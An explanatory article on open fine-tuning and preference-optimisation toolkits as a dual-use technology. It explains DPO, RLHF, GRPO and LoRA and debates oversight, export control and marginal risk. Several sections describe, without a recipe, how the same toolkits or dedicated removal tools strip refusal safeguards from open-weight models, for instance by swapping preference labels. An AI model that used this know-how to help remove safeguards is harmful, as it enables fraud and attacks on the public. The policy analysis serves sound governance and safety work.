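# Open alignment tools as a dual-use capability: the dispute over cheap removal of AI safeguards

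## What open alignment tools are and how they change a model

Open alignment tools are free, publicly available programs for changing a language model's behavior after its main training. A developer supplies a trained model and either a set of examples or a rule for scoring answers, and the software adjusts the model until its output fits them better. Companies and university groups use these tools to make models follow instructions, keep to a house style, solve mathematics problems or decline dangerous requests. The same software can also train a model to stop declining dangerous requests, so some people want governments and publishers to treat it as a dual-use technology. Others think that would be a mistake.

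### Pretraining, and why refusal comes late

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to convert text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). During pretraining, a developer runs the model over a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, credit this phase with the model's grasp of language, its knowledge of the world and its reasoning. They also note that the training objective favours statistically likely text, whether or not it is true or safe. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a dangerous question by answering it, changing the subject or adding more questions, depending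 on which documents the wording resembles.

Models mostly learn to refuse requests after pretraining, in a stage called post-training. Developers train the model on examples of how an assistant should respond, including to requests it should turn down, and then reinforce those responses. This is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small set of examples. Refusal is the main example of a safeguard, meaning behaviour that a developer trains into a model to prevent harmful use. Because the model already has its knowledge by this stage, it can learn to decline questions about a subject without forgetting the subject. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, which leaves less dangerous knowledge to recover if the safeguards are removed.

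Who can continue training a model depends on who holds its weights, the parameters learned in training. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so customers can send the model requests but can change it only by the means the company offers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and can continue its training in any direction from where the developer stopped. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing such models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and observed that users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned versions.

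### The main training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of them. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. This works well for imitation, but according to Srivastava and Aggarwal, predicting tokens is only an indirect proxy for qualities of a whole answer, such as helpfulness or safety.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons to train for those qualities. The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model is trained on their choices to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. The usual algorithm, proximal policy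 optimisation (PPO), weakens the training signal once an update has moved a probability too far from its old value. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise it can drift into gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Srivastava and Aggarwal cite OpenAI's InstructGPT as the demonstration that RLHF improves instruction-following and reduces harmful output.

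This method takes a lot of computing power, though. Besides the model in training, the developer typically has to run a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a value network, which estimates how well an unfinished answer will eventually score. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the value network adds to the memory and computation needed for reasoning tasks, and that its inaccurate estimates cause instability on long answers. Human judgements also cost money, and some developers now replace them with the judgements of another AI system.

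Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of this. It is a form of preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers marked or scored as better than others. DPO needs the model, a frozen reference copy and a file of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing).

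The derivation is short, and Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, set it out. Assume that a hidden reward $r$ lies behind people's choices, and that the chance of their choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Assume also that the ideal model earns as much reward as it can while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for straying from the reference model. That ideal has an exact form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that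 depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels on subtraction. The reward model has dropped out, and what remains is a loss that a program can compute from the language model's own probabilities:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

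Here, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all triples. Training adjusts the weights to make $L$ smaller.

In a harmless example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the two candidate answers are "Canberra" and a paragraph on how Canberra came to be chosen. The developer wants short answers and labels "Canberra" as preferred. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Partway through training, the log-ratio for the short answer is +2, meaning that answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before. The log-ratio for the paragraph is −3, meaning it is about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the quantity inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the loss is about 0.47.

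Swapping the labels alone changes the quantity inside the sigmoid to −0.5 and raises the loss to about 0.97. Training then pushes the model towards long answers instead, and the gradient is about 65% larger because the model's current preference contradicts the labels.

The formula has no term for whether a preference is good. The label $y_w$ means only that a person or program marked that answer as the winner. The calculation is the same whether the answers being compared are short and long, polite and rude, or cautious and reckless, and whichever of the two is marked as the winner. Training a real model may still take more effort in one direction than the other, because the effort also depends on the data and on what the model learned earlier.

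DPO is appealing because it is simple. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that it matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on controlling sentiment and on summarisation, with much less complexity. Tutunov and colleagues list some drawbacks: it can favour answers outside the intended range, it does worse than methods that keep generating new answers during training, and it sometimes makes a model less effective overall.

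Like PPO and unlike DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses fresh answers that the model writes during training, but it doesn't need a value network. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores each, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are right, they score above average and become more probable, while the wrong ones become less probable. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. The project page for Hugging Face's *TRL*, a software library discussed below, describes GRPO as using less memory than PPO and lists DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model as trained with it. The same page lists Meta's Llama 3 among many models trained with DPO. GRPO takes the developer's preferences from the scoring rule instead of a file of labels, and it too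 works with whatever rule it is given.

### Low-rank adaptation

All of these methods adjust a model's weights. Adjusting every weight in a large model takes far more memory than running it, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) brought fine-tuning within ordinary budgets by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

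Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves that grid unchanged and learns two thin ones, for instance 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is the same size as the original and is added to it. Together, the thin grids hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% of the full count. Their product can express only a limited range of changes (hence "low-rank"), but that range is wide enough for many adjustments of tone, format or behaviour. A common variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at lower precision. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* gives a peak memory use of 21.1 gigabytes for training a model of 26.4 billion parameters this way, which fits on one 24-gigabyte graphics card.

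### The toolkits in 2026

The mathematics behind the methods is published, and the core of DPO takes only a few lines of code. An alignment toolkit is general-purpose open software for fine-tuning and preference optimisation. It handles the tedious rest of the work: loading many families of model, fitting the job into memory, spreading it over several machines, and saving progress.

Hugging Face maintains the most widely downloaded of these tools, TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning). *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes a research codebase, begun more than six years earlier, that became infrastructure almost by accident. It now implements more than 75 post-training methods, and people can run it from a command line without writing any code. Other projects had built directly on TRL, so renaming an argument could break their software. The March release of version 1.0 was partly a promise to stop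 making such breaking changes. TRL's ownership is also changing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions the chip maker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

The San Francisco company Axolotl AI maintains Axolotl, one of the projects built on TRL. According to Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework*, users can prepare data, train a model and evaluate it with a single settings file, and can choose from methods including DPO and GRPO. NeuronFeed's *The fine-tuner's default toolkit* lists the research collective Nous Research and the cloud platforms Modal and Replicate among Axolotl's users.

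Unsloth also builds on TRL, but focuses on speed and memory use. Its founders, Daniel Han and Michael Han, run it as a start-up, and Y Combinator's *Unsloth AI* credits it with over 10 million model downloads a month. Unsloth has done the most to make training accessible to non-specialists. It now offers a graphical interface that trains more than 500 models on the user's own computer and can build a training set from the user's PDFs and spreadsheets. Wagner (2026) presented its desktop app to educators in *Everything on One Machine*.

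LLaMA-Factory, published on GitHub by a developer called hiyouga, also aims to be easy to use and covers more than 100 models. It lists Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud arm Aliyun as users. OpenRLHF is meant for larger jobs and more expert users. It places the several models that RLHF requires on different processors and coordinates them. vLLM (2025), whose software OpenRLHF uses to generate answers quickly, lists Google, ByteDance, Alibaba and Meituan among OpenRLHF's users. OpenRLHF also cites its use in a Carnegie Mellon course and in research from MIT, Microsoft and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

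Newer competing tools are catching up. veRL has a design similar to OpenRLHF's and has handled models of 671 billion parameters. ms-swift, from the ModelScope project, supports more than 600 models. By contrast, torchtune had gone 11 months without a release by March 2026, though people still downloaded it in large numbers.

The table below gives monthly downloads from Hugging Face's comparison and stars, which are users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. The star counts for Unsloth, LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift come from Star History's *unslothai/unsloth* (2026), *hiyouga/LlamaFactory* (2026) and *modelscope/ms-swift* (2026). The count for OpenRLHF comes from Enterprise DNA, the count for Axolotl from SourcePulse's *axolotl by axolotl-ai-cloud*, and the rest from Hugging Face.

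| Toolkit | Downloads a month, March 2026 | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 (March 2026) |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 (March 2026) |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 (March 2026) |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 71,500 (May 2026) |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 10,152 (November 2026) |
| Unsloth | no figure | 79,900 (November 2026) |
| Axolotl | no figure | 11,647 (undated) |
| ms-swift | no figure | 16,100 (November 2026) |

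These columns measure different things, and neither is a count of people. LLaMA-Factory has about four times TRL's stars but less than a hundredth of its downloads. Automated systems constantly reinstall packages, which inflates download counts, while many users copy code directly from GitHub, which download counts don't include. Hugging Face acknowledges that most deployments are private and that TRL's full reach is hard to measure. The figures also don't measure what people train models to do. A download is counted the same way whether the user teaches a customer-service model to refuse abusive requests or to comply with them.

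### General toolkits and purpose-built removal tools

Alignment toolkits and removal tools are easy to confuse, but only removal tools are built specifically to strip safeguards from a model. The user's data or scoring rule determines how a toolkit changes a model. Many removal tools also skip training and alter the weights directly, so they need neither DPO nor any of the libraries in the table.

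General fine-tuning toolkits and dedicated removal tools can produce similar models. A stripped model is an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, and Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating such removal in July 2026. The tags are evidence that stripped models are available, but weak evidence of how they were made, because the total does not separate models fine-tuned with a general toolkit from those made with a removal tool. This matters for policy because, if removal tools account for most of the 6,500, restricting general toolkits such as TRL or Axolotl would do little to reduce the number.

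Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool, says that most demand for stripped models comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). The security expert Alan Woodward, quoted in the same article, sees clear risks in giving such models away but accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. A tool's specialised purpose therefore does not prove that it is meant for harm, although it does make the tool a narrower target for regulation than a library with 75 methods.

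### Dual use, and the question at issue

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Export-control officials apply the term to goods with civilian and military uses. Biologists have a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

Alignment toolkits are dual-use in the broad sense, as are compilers and search engines. That alone is not enough reason to supervise them, because no authority could supervise everything with a harmful use. The serious disagreement is over whether the toolkits come close to the stricter category, which depends on how directly they lead to grave harm and how much they add to what people could do without them.

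The dispute is over whether open alignment tools make safeguards as much easier to remove as they make them to add, and what policy should follow. Supporters of dual-use oversight want someone to review the riskiest tools and methods before publication and, in some cases, to control who gets them. Defenders of open tools would leave the software unrestricted because, they say, safety research depends on it. A third group would make model developers responsible for testing their models and making the safeguards harder to remove before releasing the weights, which cannot be recalled. Others would regulate the sites that host models stripped of safeguards, the services that train or run them, and the people who use them to do harm.

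## The case for putting alignment tools under dual-use oversight

One argument for oversight is that toolkits such as TRL and Unsloth handle the engineering, so a person who wants to change what a model refuses needs far less skill than before, though they still need suitable data. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) compare this with synthetic biology, where the Registry of Standard Biological Parts, a catalogue of interchangeable genetic components, made do-it-yourself construction easier. They argue that standardised tools and cheap fine-tuning put capable models within reach of more people, including people who would misuse them.

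Nobody can recall a tool after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about open weights, and it holds equally for open software, because every copy goes on working even if the maintainer deletes the repository. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. That favours waiting when the consequences are very uncertain.

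The people who decide on a release also gain users, reputation and sometimes investors from it, while the harm from a later fraud or cyberattack falls on strangers. Good judgement by individual developers offers little protection because of what Wasil and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call the unilateralist's curse: when many groups can each act alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose ten teams independently develop the same harmful tool, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one team releases it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Supporters of oversight therefore want someone outside the team to examine the tool before it is released.

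These arguments apply better to future tools than to existing ones, because reviewing TRL now would not bring back the copies that people have already downloaded. Releasing any compiler or textbook is also irreversible, so irreversibility supports review only where the possible harm is grave.

### Extending DURC to generative AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose treating generative AI as dual-use research of concern. They take their definition from the Fink Report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council. The definition covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Its wording doesn't limit it to biology. They reject the looser sense of dual use, "usable for good or bad", because it would include kitchen knives, and suggest requiring a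 demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

In 2007 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity listed seven kinds of experiment that should raise concern. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote each one for AI.

| Original category in biology | Version for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Malicious uses such as persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
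| Disrupts immunity or immunisation without justification | Models that outpace countermeasures such as watermarks, fact-checking and content moderation |
| Helps an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, and release without enough protection against copying the model |
| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Disguising malicious code or intent, and producing text faster than people can control it |
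| Changes the range of hosts an agent can infect | Falling costs, which widen the range of people able to misuse a model |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Growing dependence on AI-generated content and loss of trust in information |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | New kinds of harm, and known ones such as phishing in automated form |

The row on host range is the closest match to alignment toolkits, since its evidence includes cheap fine-tuning. Safeguard removal would have fit in the row on immunity, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis use that row for defences outside the model, such as watermarks.

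The AI versions of these categories are somewhat less precise than the biological ones. In biology, the categories identify experiments by their expected result, so a laboratory can ask whether a planned experiment would make a vaccine ineffective. Most of the AI versions describe effects of the technology as a whole, such as growing dependence on AI-generated content, which results from any popular chatbot. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this breadth and would classify powerful generative AI research in general as DURC. But if nearly every project in a field is "of concern", the label doesn't help a reviewer with limited time choose which to examine.

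They would attach fairly light duties to dual-use classification. It would not mean prohibition, and they allow that voluntary commitments might be enough. They recommend testing models for deliberate abuse and unintended harm and publishing the results with the model, checking training data, watermarking output, avoiding filtering so heavy that it sterilises language, and writing norms for sharing responsibility among everyone from programmers to users. None of these recommendations involves reviewing, licensing or withholding fine-tuning software. They list open-source platforms among the parties that should share responsibility, but give them no specific duties.

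Grinbaum and Adomaitis also concede that DURC policy works largely through government research funding, which is absent where private companies pay for the research. For the same reason, conditions on research grants would give a government little control over the main alignment toolkits, which companies and independent developers maintain.

### Review before publication

Wasil and colleagues make more concrete proposals for the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, naming OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as the leaders. Each company would set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. Before the company published a potentially dual-use paper or shared a model, board members would read the abstract, skim the rest and decide whether the work needed a full review. If it did, they could recommend publishing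 it, withholding it or publishing it with some details removed. Each company would decide whether that advice was binding.

The workload looks manageable, since OpenAI's research page listed 18 publications for 2022 and Wasil and colleagues expect a board to send only three to ten major decisions to full review. They acknowledge a weakness that seems more serious, which is that an employee who knows the company's leaders are eager to release something may fear retaliation for advising against it.

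Researchers would also fill out a questionnaire before major decisions, covering dual-use considerations, long-term catastrophic risk, effects on competition between laboratories, alternatives to full disclosure, and the general risks and benefits of sharing. Wasil and colleagues cite safety checklists in aviation and surgery as precedents, but warn that people may treat the form as a formality and rationalise a decision they have already made.

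The third proposal is to delay publication. Scientists would write up a risky finding, timestamp it, and store it in an encrypted private repository with their reasons for withholding it. They would publish once another team had published something similar, or after a set period. The physicist Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century, when he announced his law of springs as an anagram to secure credit for it without revealing it. Wasil and colleagues don't settle whether such delays reduce misuse in practice.

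The proposals cover papers, models, datasets and training results, and could apply to a method such as DPO. But they bind only the companies that adopt them. DPO came from researchers at Stanford and GRPO from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a board at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have seen either method before publication. It would not have seen new versions of TRL or Axolotl either.

The US government's AI risk review excludes open-weight models, which anyone can modify with a toolkit. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues for ending this exclusion, which it attributes partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

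Neither Grinbaum and Adomaitis nor Wasil and colleagues call for restrictions on a general preference-optimisation library such as TRL, and the US and Chinese export measures described below don't single one out. Their proposals and these measures concern models, weights and research findings, so the case for overseeing general toolkits is an extrapolation from them. Others may have proposed restricting such libraries directly.

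### Export law and published code

Licensing would go further than review by requiring developers to get official permission before distributing a tool. The United States already licenses some software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that exports under these rules include both sending controlled technology abroad and releasing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the country, which the rules call a deemed export.

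Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution, such as an open-source toolkit on GitHub. If a fine-tuning tool were on the control list, an American company might therefore need a licence to show the source code to one foreign engineer, but wouldn't need one to publish it for everyone.

Congress or BIS could narrow the exemption. But anyone abroad can download from a public repository, so requiring an export licence for open-source code would amount to requiring a licence to publish it. That raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Harvard Law Review notes that the exemption broadly reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that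 any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Source code that people write for others to read and adapt has, if anything, a stronger claim to protection than weights, which are files of numbers.

BIS's most ambitious attempt to control AI models did not cover alignment tools. In January 2025 it created a control on the weights of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that the control excluded published weights and did not necessarily extend to a model's architecture or ancillary code. *The open weight paradox* says the exemptions were so broad that the rule was largely symbolic. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

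A threshold of this sort can identify a powerful model but does little to detect later changes to it. The rule counted fine-tuning towards the total, but fine-tuning can add very little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model of 26.4 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. That is roughly a sixty-millionth of the threshold, whatever the fine-tuning is for.

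Another route is the catch-all provisions, which NSPC Batten (2025), a national-security policy centre at the University of Virginia, says could in theory require a licence for model-training software when the exporter knows of a potential military use. The centre considers such knowledge nearly impossible to demonstrate from code or changes in weights, and notes that GitHub repositories fall outside any licensing regime. When strangers download software anonymously, its maintainer knows even less about their plans than an ordinary exporter knows about a buyer's.

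Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work afterwards, "but only at the right chokepoints". By that test, a public toolkit is a poor place to intervene because it has many copies and no gatekeeper. Companies that rent out computing power or host models are fewer and easier to find, which is one reason some people would rather regulate them.

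### The June 2026 directive

The United States has used export law to restrict access to an AI model over a suspected failure of its safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

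Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. Such letters skip the public consultation that a new rule would require, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, recounts. The letter's legal basis was weak. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that it cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by particular countries but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that using a model over the internet is an export, which is that the user receives only an answer, not the weights or the code.

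The legal obstacle to controlling exports of an open toolkit would be the exemption for published software. It would be clear what was being exported, because handing over source code is the standard example of a release of technology.

Supporters of oversight can fairly cite the episode as evidence that a government may treat a defeated safeguard as a national-security matter and act overnight. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without it, and that no developer can yet make safeguards perfectly resistant. It also argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

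The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted them on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026), Commerce did so after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the reversal showed that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Lawfare reported that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order, under a permissive licence that lets businesses run it on their own hardware.

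The order could take effect within hours because one company ran the models on servers it controlled. If Hugging Face received a similar order about TRL, it could take down its own copy and stop issuing updates, but it couldn't disable copies on other people's computers.

### China's draft list

China's draft export controls of October 2026 set a different boundary. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the 40 additions to the country's export catalogue. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The prohibited group includes core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government affairs.

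The June directive restricted access to hosted models. The Chinese draft would instead regulate the transfer of the underlying technology and its deployment on servers overseas. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, even if the models were on the list. This at least avoids the question of whether reading a chatbot's answer counts as receiving an export.

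Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. So the Chinese government wants some say over open releases before they happen, which is closer to what supporters of oversight want than anything in US export law. But the exemption would protect the published versions of Chinese toolkits such as ms-swift, just as section 734.7 protects TRL, because both governments have concluded that there is little point in licensing what is already public.

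### Defining the tools to control

Review, licensing and export control all need a definition of what they cover. The main objection to oversight is that any definition broad enough to cover alignment toolkits would also cover most machine-learning software.

The objection succeeds against oversight of general toolkits. A law covering all software that can change whether a language model refuses a request would apply to TRL and Axolotl. It would also apply to PyTorch, the general machine-learning library they run on, because a programmer can write the core of DPO on top of it in a few lines. Even a hospital's program for teaching a model its report format would be covered. Restricting the law to preference optimisation would leave out supervised fine-tuning, which can also change refusals. An inspector could not look for a dangerous part of the code either, because the loss function is the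 same whichever answers the user prefers.

Supporters of oversight can narrow their proposal to tools built specifically to remove safeguards. A hospital doesn't need such a tool, and developers usually advertise what the tool is for. The narrower scope also fits the DURC definition better, because removing safeguards is the tool's ordinary use. US copyright law offers a precedent, since it bans trafficking in tools designed primarily to circumvent the technical protection of copyrighted works without banning general-purpose software.

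This reply answers the objection about breadth, but developers can easily disguise a tool's purpose. They could describe a removal tool as a general editor of model behaviour, or add the same function to a larger library. Researchers who study how refusal works write some of the same code, and security professionals who use stripped models to investigate vulnerabilities would need an exemption, which somebody would have to administer. Removal tools already published would remain in circulation, and developers in other countries could keep releasing new ones.

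A person who can't get a removal tool can also use a general toolkit and supply the data, so a narrow rule would prevent only the misuse that this extra work deters. The tags on Hugging Face's stripped models don't show how many people already do this. A narrow rule also has much less support from the argument about packaging, because it would leave easy-to-use general toolkits unregulated.

The most defensible form of oversight is therefore narrow. Developers of new tools built specifically to remove safeguards would submit those tools for review before release, and general toolkits would stay unregulated. This would burden few people, and it would be worth doing if removing safeguards is still much harder with a general toolkit than with a purpose-built tool.

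## The case for leaving the tools open

People who oppose restricting alignment tools accept that someone can use TRL or Unsloth to weaken a model's refusals, but they don't think this possibility alone justifies control. They want evidence that a particular release makes a particular harm more likely, and they want regulators to weigh that harm against what the public would lose from restrictions.

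The recent debate has mostly been about open-weight models, and only indirectly about the software that modifies them. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open weights. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. In the letter, Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Part of this argument also applies to toolkits, because the right to modify a model is of little use without software for doing so.

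Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia, whose chips run open models, launched an alliance that calls such models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's source of income can help predict its position. Closed laboratories stand to gain from scrutiny of open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, denies wanting a ban, and his *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. That description doesn't settle what to do about open models that have such capabilities.

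### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a six-step framework for testing claims of harm. It assesses marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. If an open model gives out biological facts that are also on Wikipedia, the facts may be alarming, but the model adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the framework for models, but it also works for software, such as a new release of a toolkit like Axolotl.

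An analyst starts by identifying the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. The claim that "criminals could retrain a model" is too vague to test. Suppose a small gang of fraudsters wants an open-weight model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, but the model refuses. The gang has a good graphics card and can follow a manual, but can't write training software. A toolkit matters much more to this gang than to an intelligence agency, whose programmers can implement DPO from the published formula.

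The analyst next assesses the risk that exists without the new release. The gang could already write the emails by hand, use an older copy of the same toolkit, or download one of the thousands of stripped models that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face. The analyst then lists existing defences. Email filters catch many phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and fraud is already a crime.

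The analyst can only then look for evidence of marginal risk, which here means successful frauds that would not have happened without the release. For this gang the number is probably close to zero, since downloading a stripped model is less work than making one. It could be higher for a new model that nobody has stripped yet, and it depends on how much time and skill the toolkit saves.

In the fifth step, the analyst asks how easily society could defend itself against whatever risk remains. The toolkit can help here, because an email provider can use the same library to fine-tune a small model that flags phishing. Last, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. The low estimate depends on the assumption that stripped models stay easy to find. If hosting sites removed them all, the gang would have more use for a toolkit, and the estimate would rise.

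The framework doesn't always favour openness. In one of their two cases, automated discovery of software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. In the other, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk, partly because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, then pass the adapted models to others with no technical skill. They still thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, many of which run on a phone or laptop, and favoured action against the adapted models and the images themselves.

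They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. Those six don't, on their own, show that open models increase the risk to society, although, as they say, this doesn't make the studies wrong. The missing evidence is equally compatible with a risk that nobody has measured properly, though defenders of open tools sometimes treat it as reassurance. The verdict on software flaws is also old. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability.

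### Baselines and small additions

A critic can object that what counts as "marginal" depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur needs 200 hours to change a model's refusals without ready-made software, and that each of five successive releases cuts the time by a third. No single release looks decisive, but together they reduce the time to about 26 hours. An assessor who compares each release only with the one before it will approve all five without examining their combined effect.

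Models with their safeguards removed are now so common that one more tool for making them adds little. But they are common partly because earlier developers released the weights and tools freely, so the baseline for judging a new tool can already include the harm under dispute.

Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, including hypothetical ones, such as releasing a model only through a company's servers. They add that the analyst must examine how well the restricted version's safeguards work, because closed models fail too. The right comparison depends on the decision. An official deciding whether to block one new version of TRL should compare it with the old versions, which will remain available either way. A legislature considering a permanent licensing rule should compare the rule with the whole series of releases it would prevent. Defenders who use the first comparison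 to argue against a permanent rule understate what the rule could achieve. The second comparison still has to include foreign software, such as ms-swift, which is Chinese. According to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* draws a more hopeful conclusion from gradual change. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that the first small attack will frighten governments into acting. The author, who is neutral on open weights, would therefore save political effort for dangers that give no such warning. He admits that there might be no attack in the interval, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is advancing quickly. A government that waits for the first attack also can't recall the tools and weights that made it possible.

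### What people do with open tools

The framework measures only risk, so anyone deciding whether to restrict a tool has to assess the benefits separately. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and does not account for unforeseen dangers.

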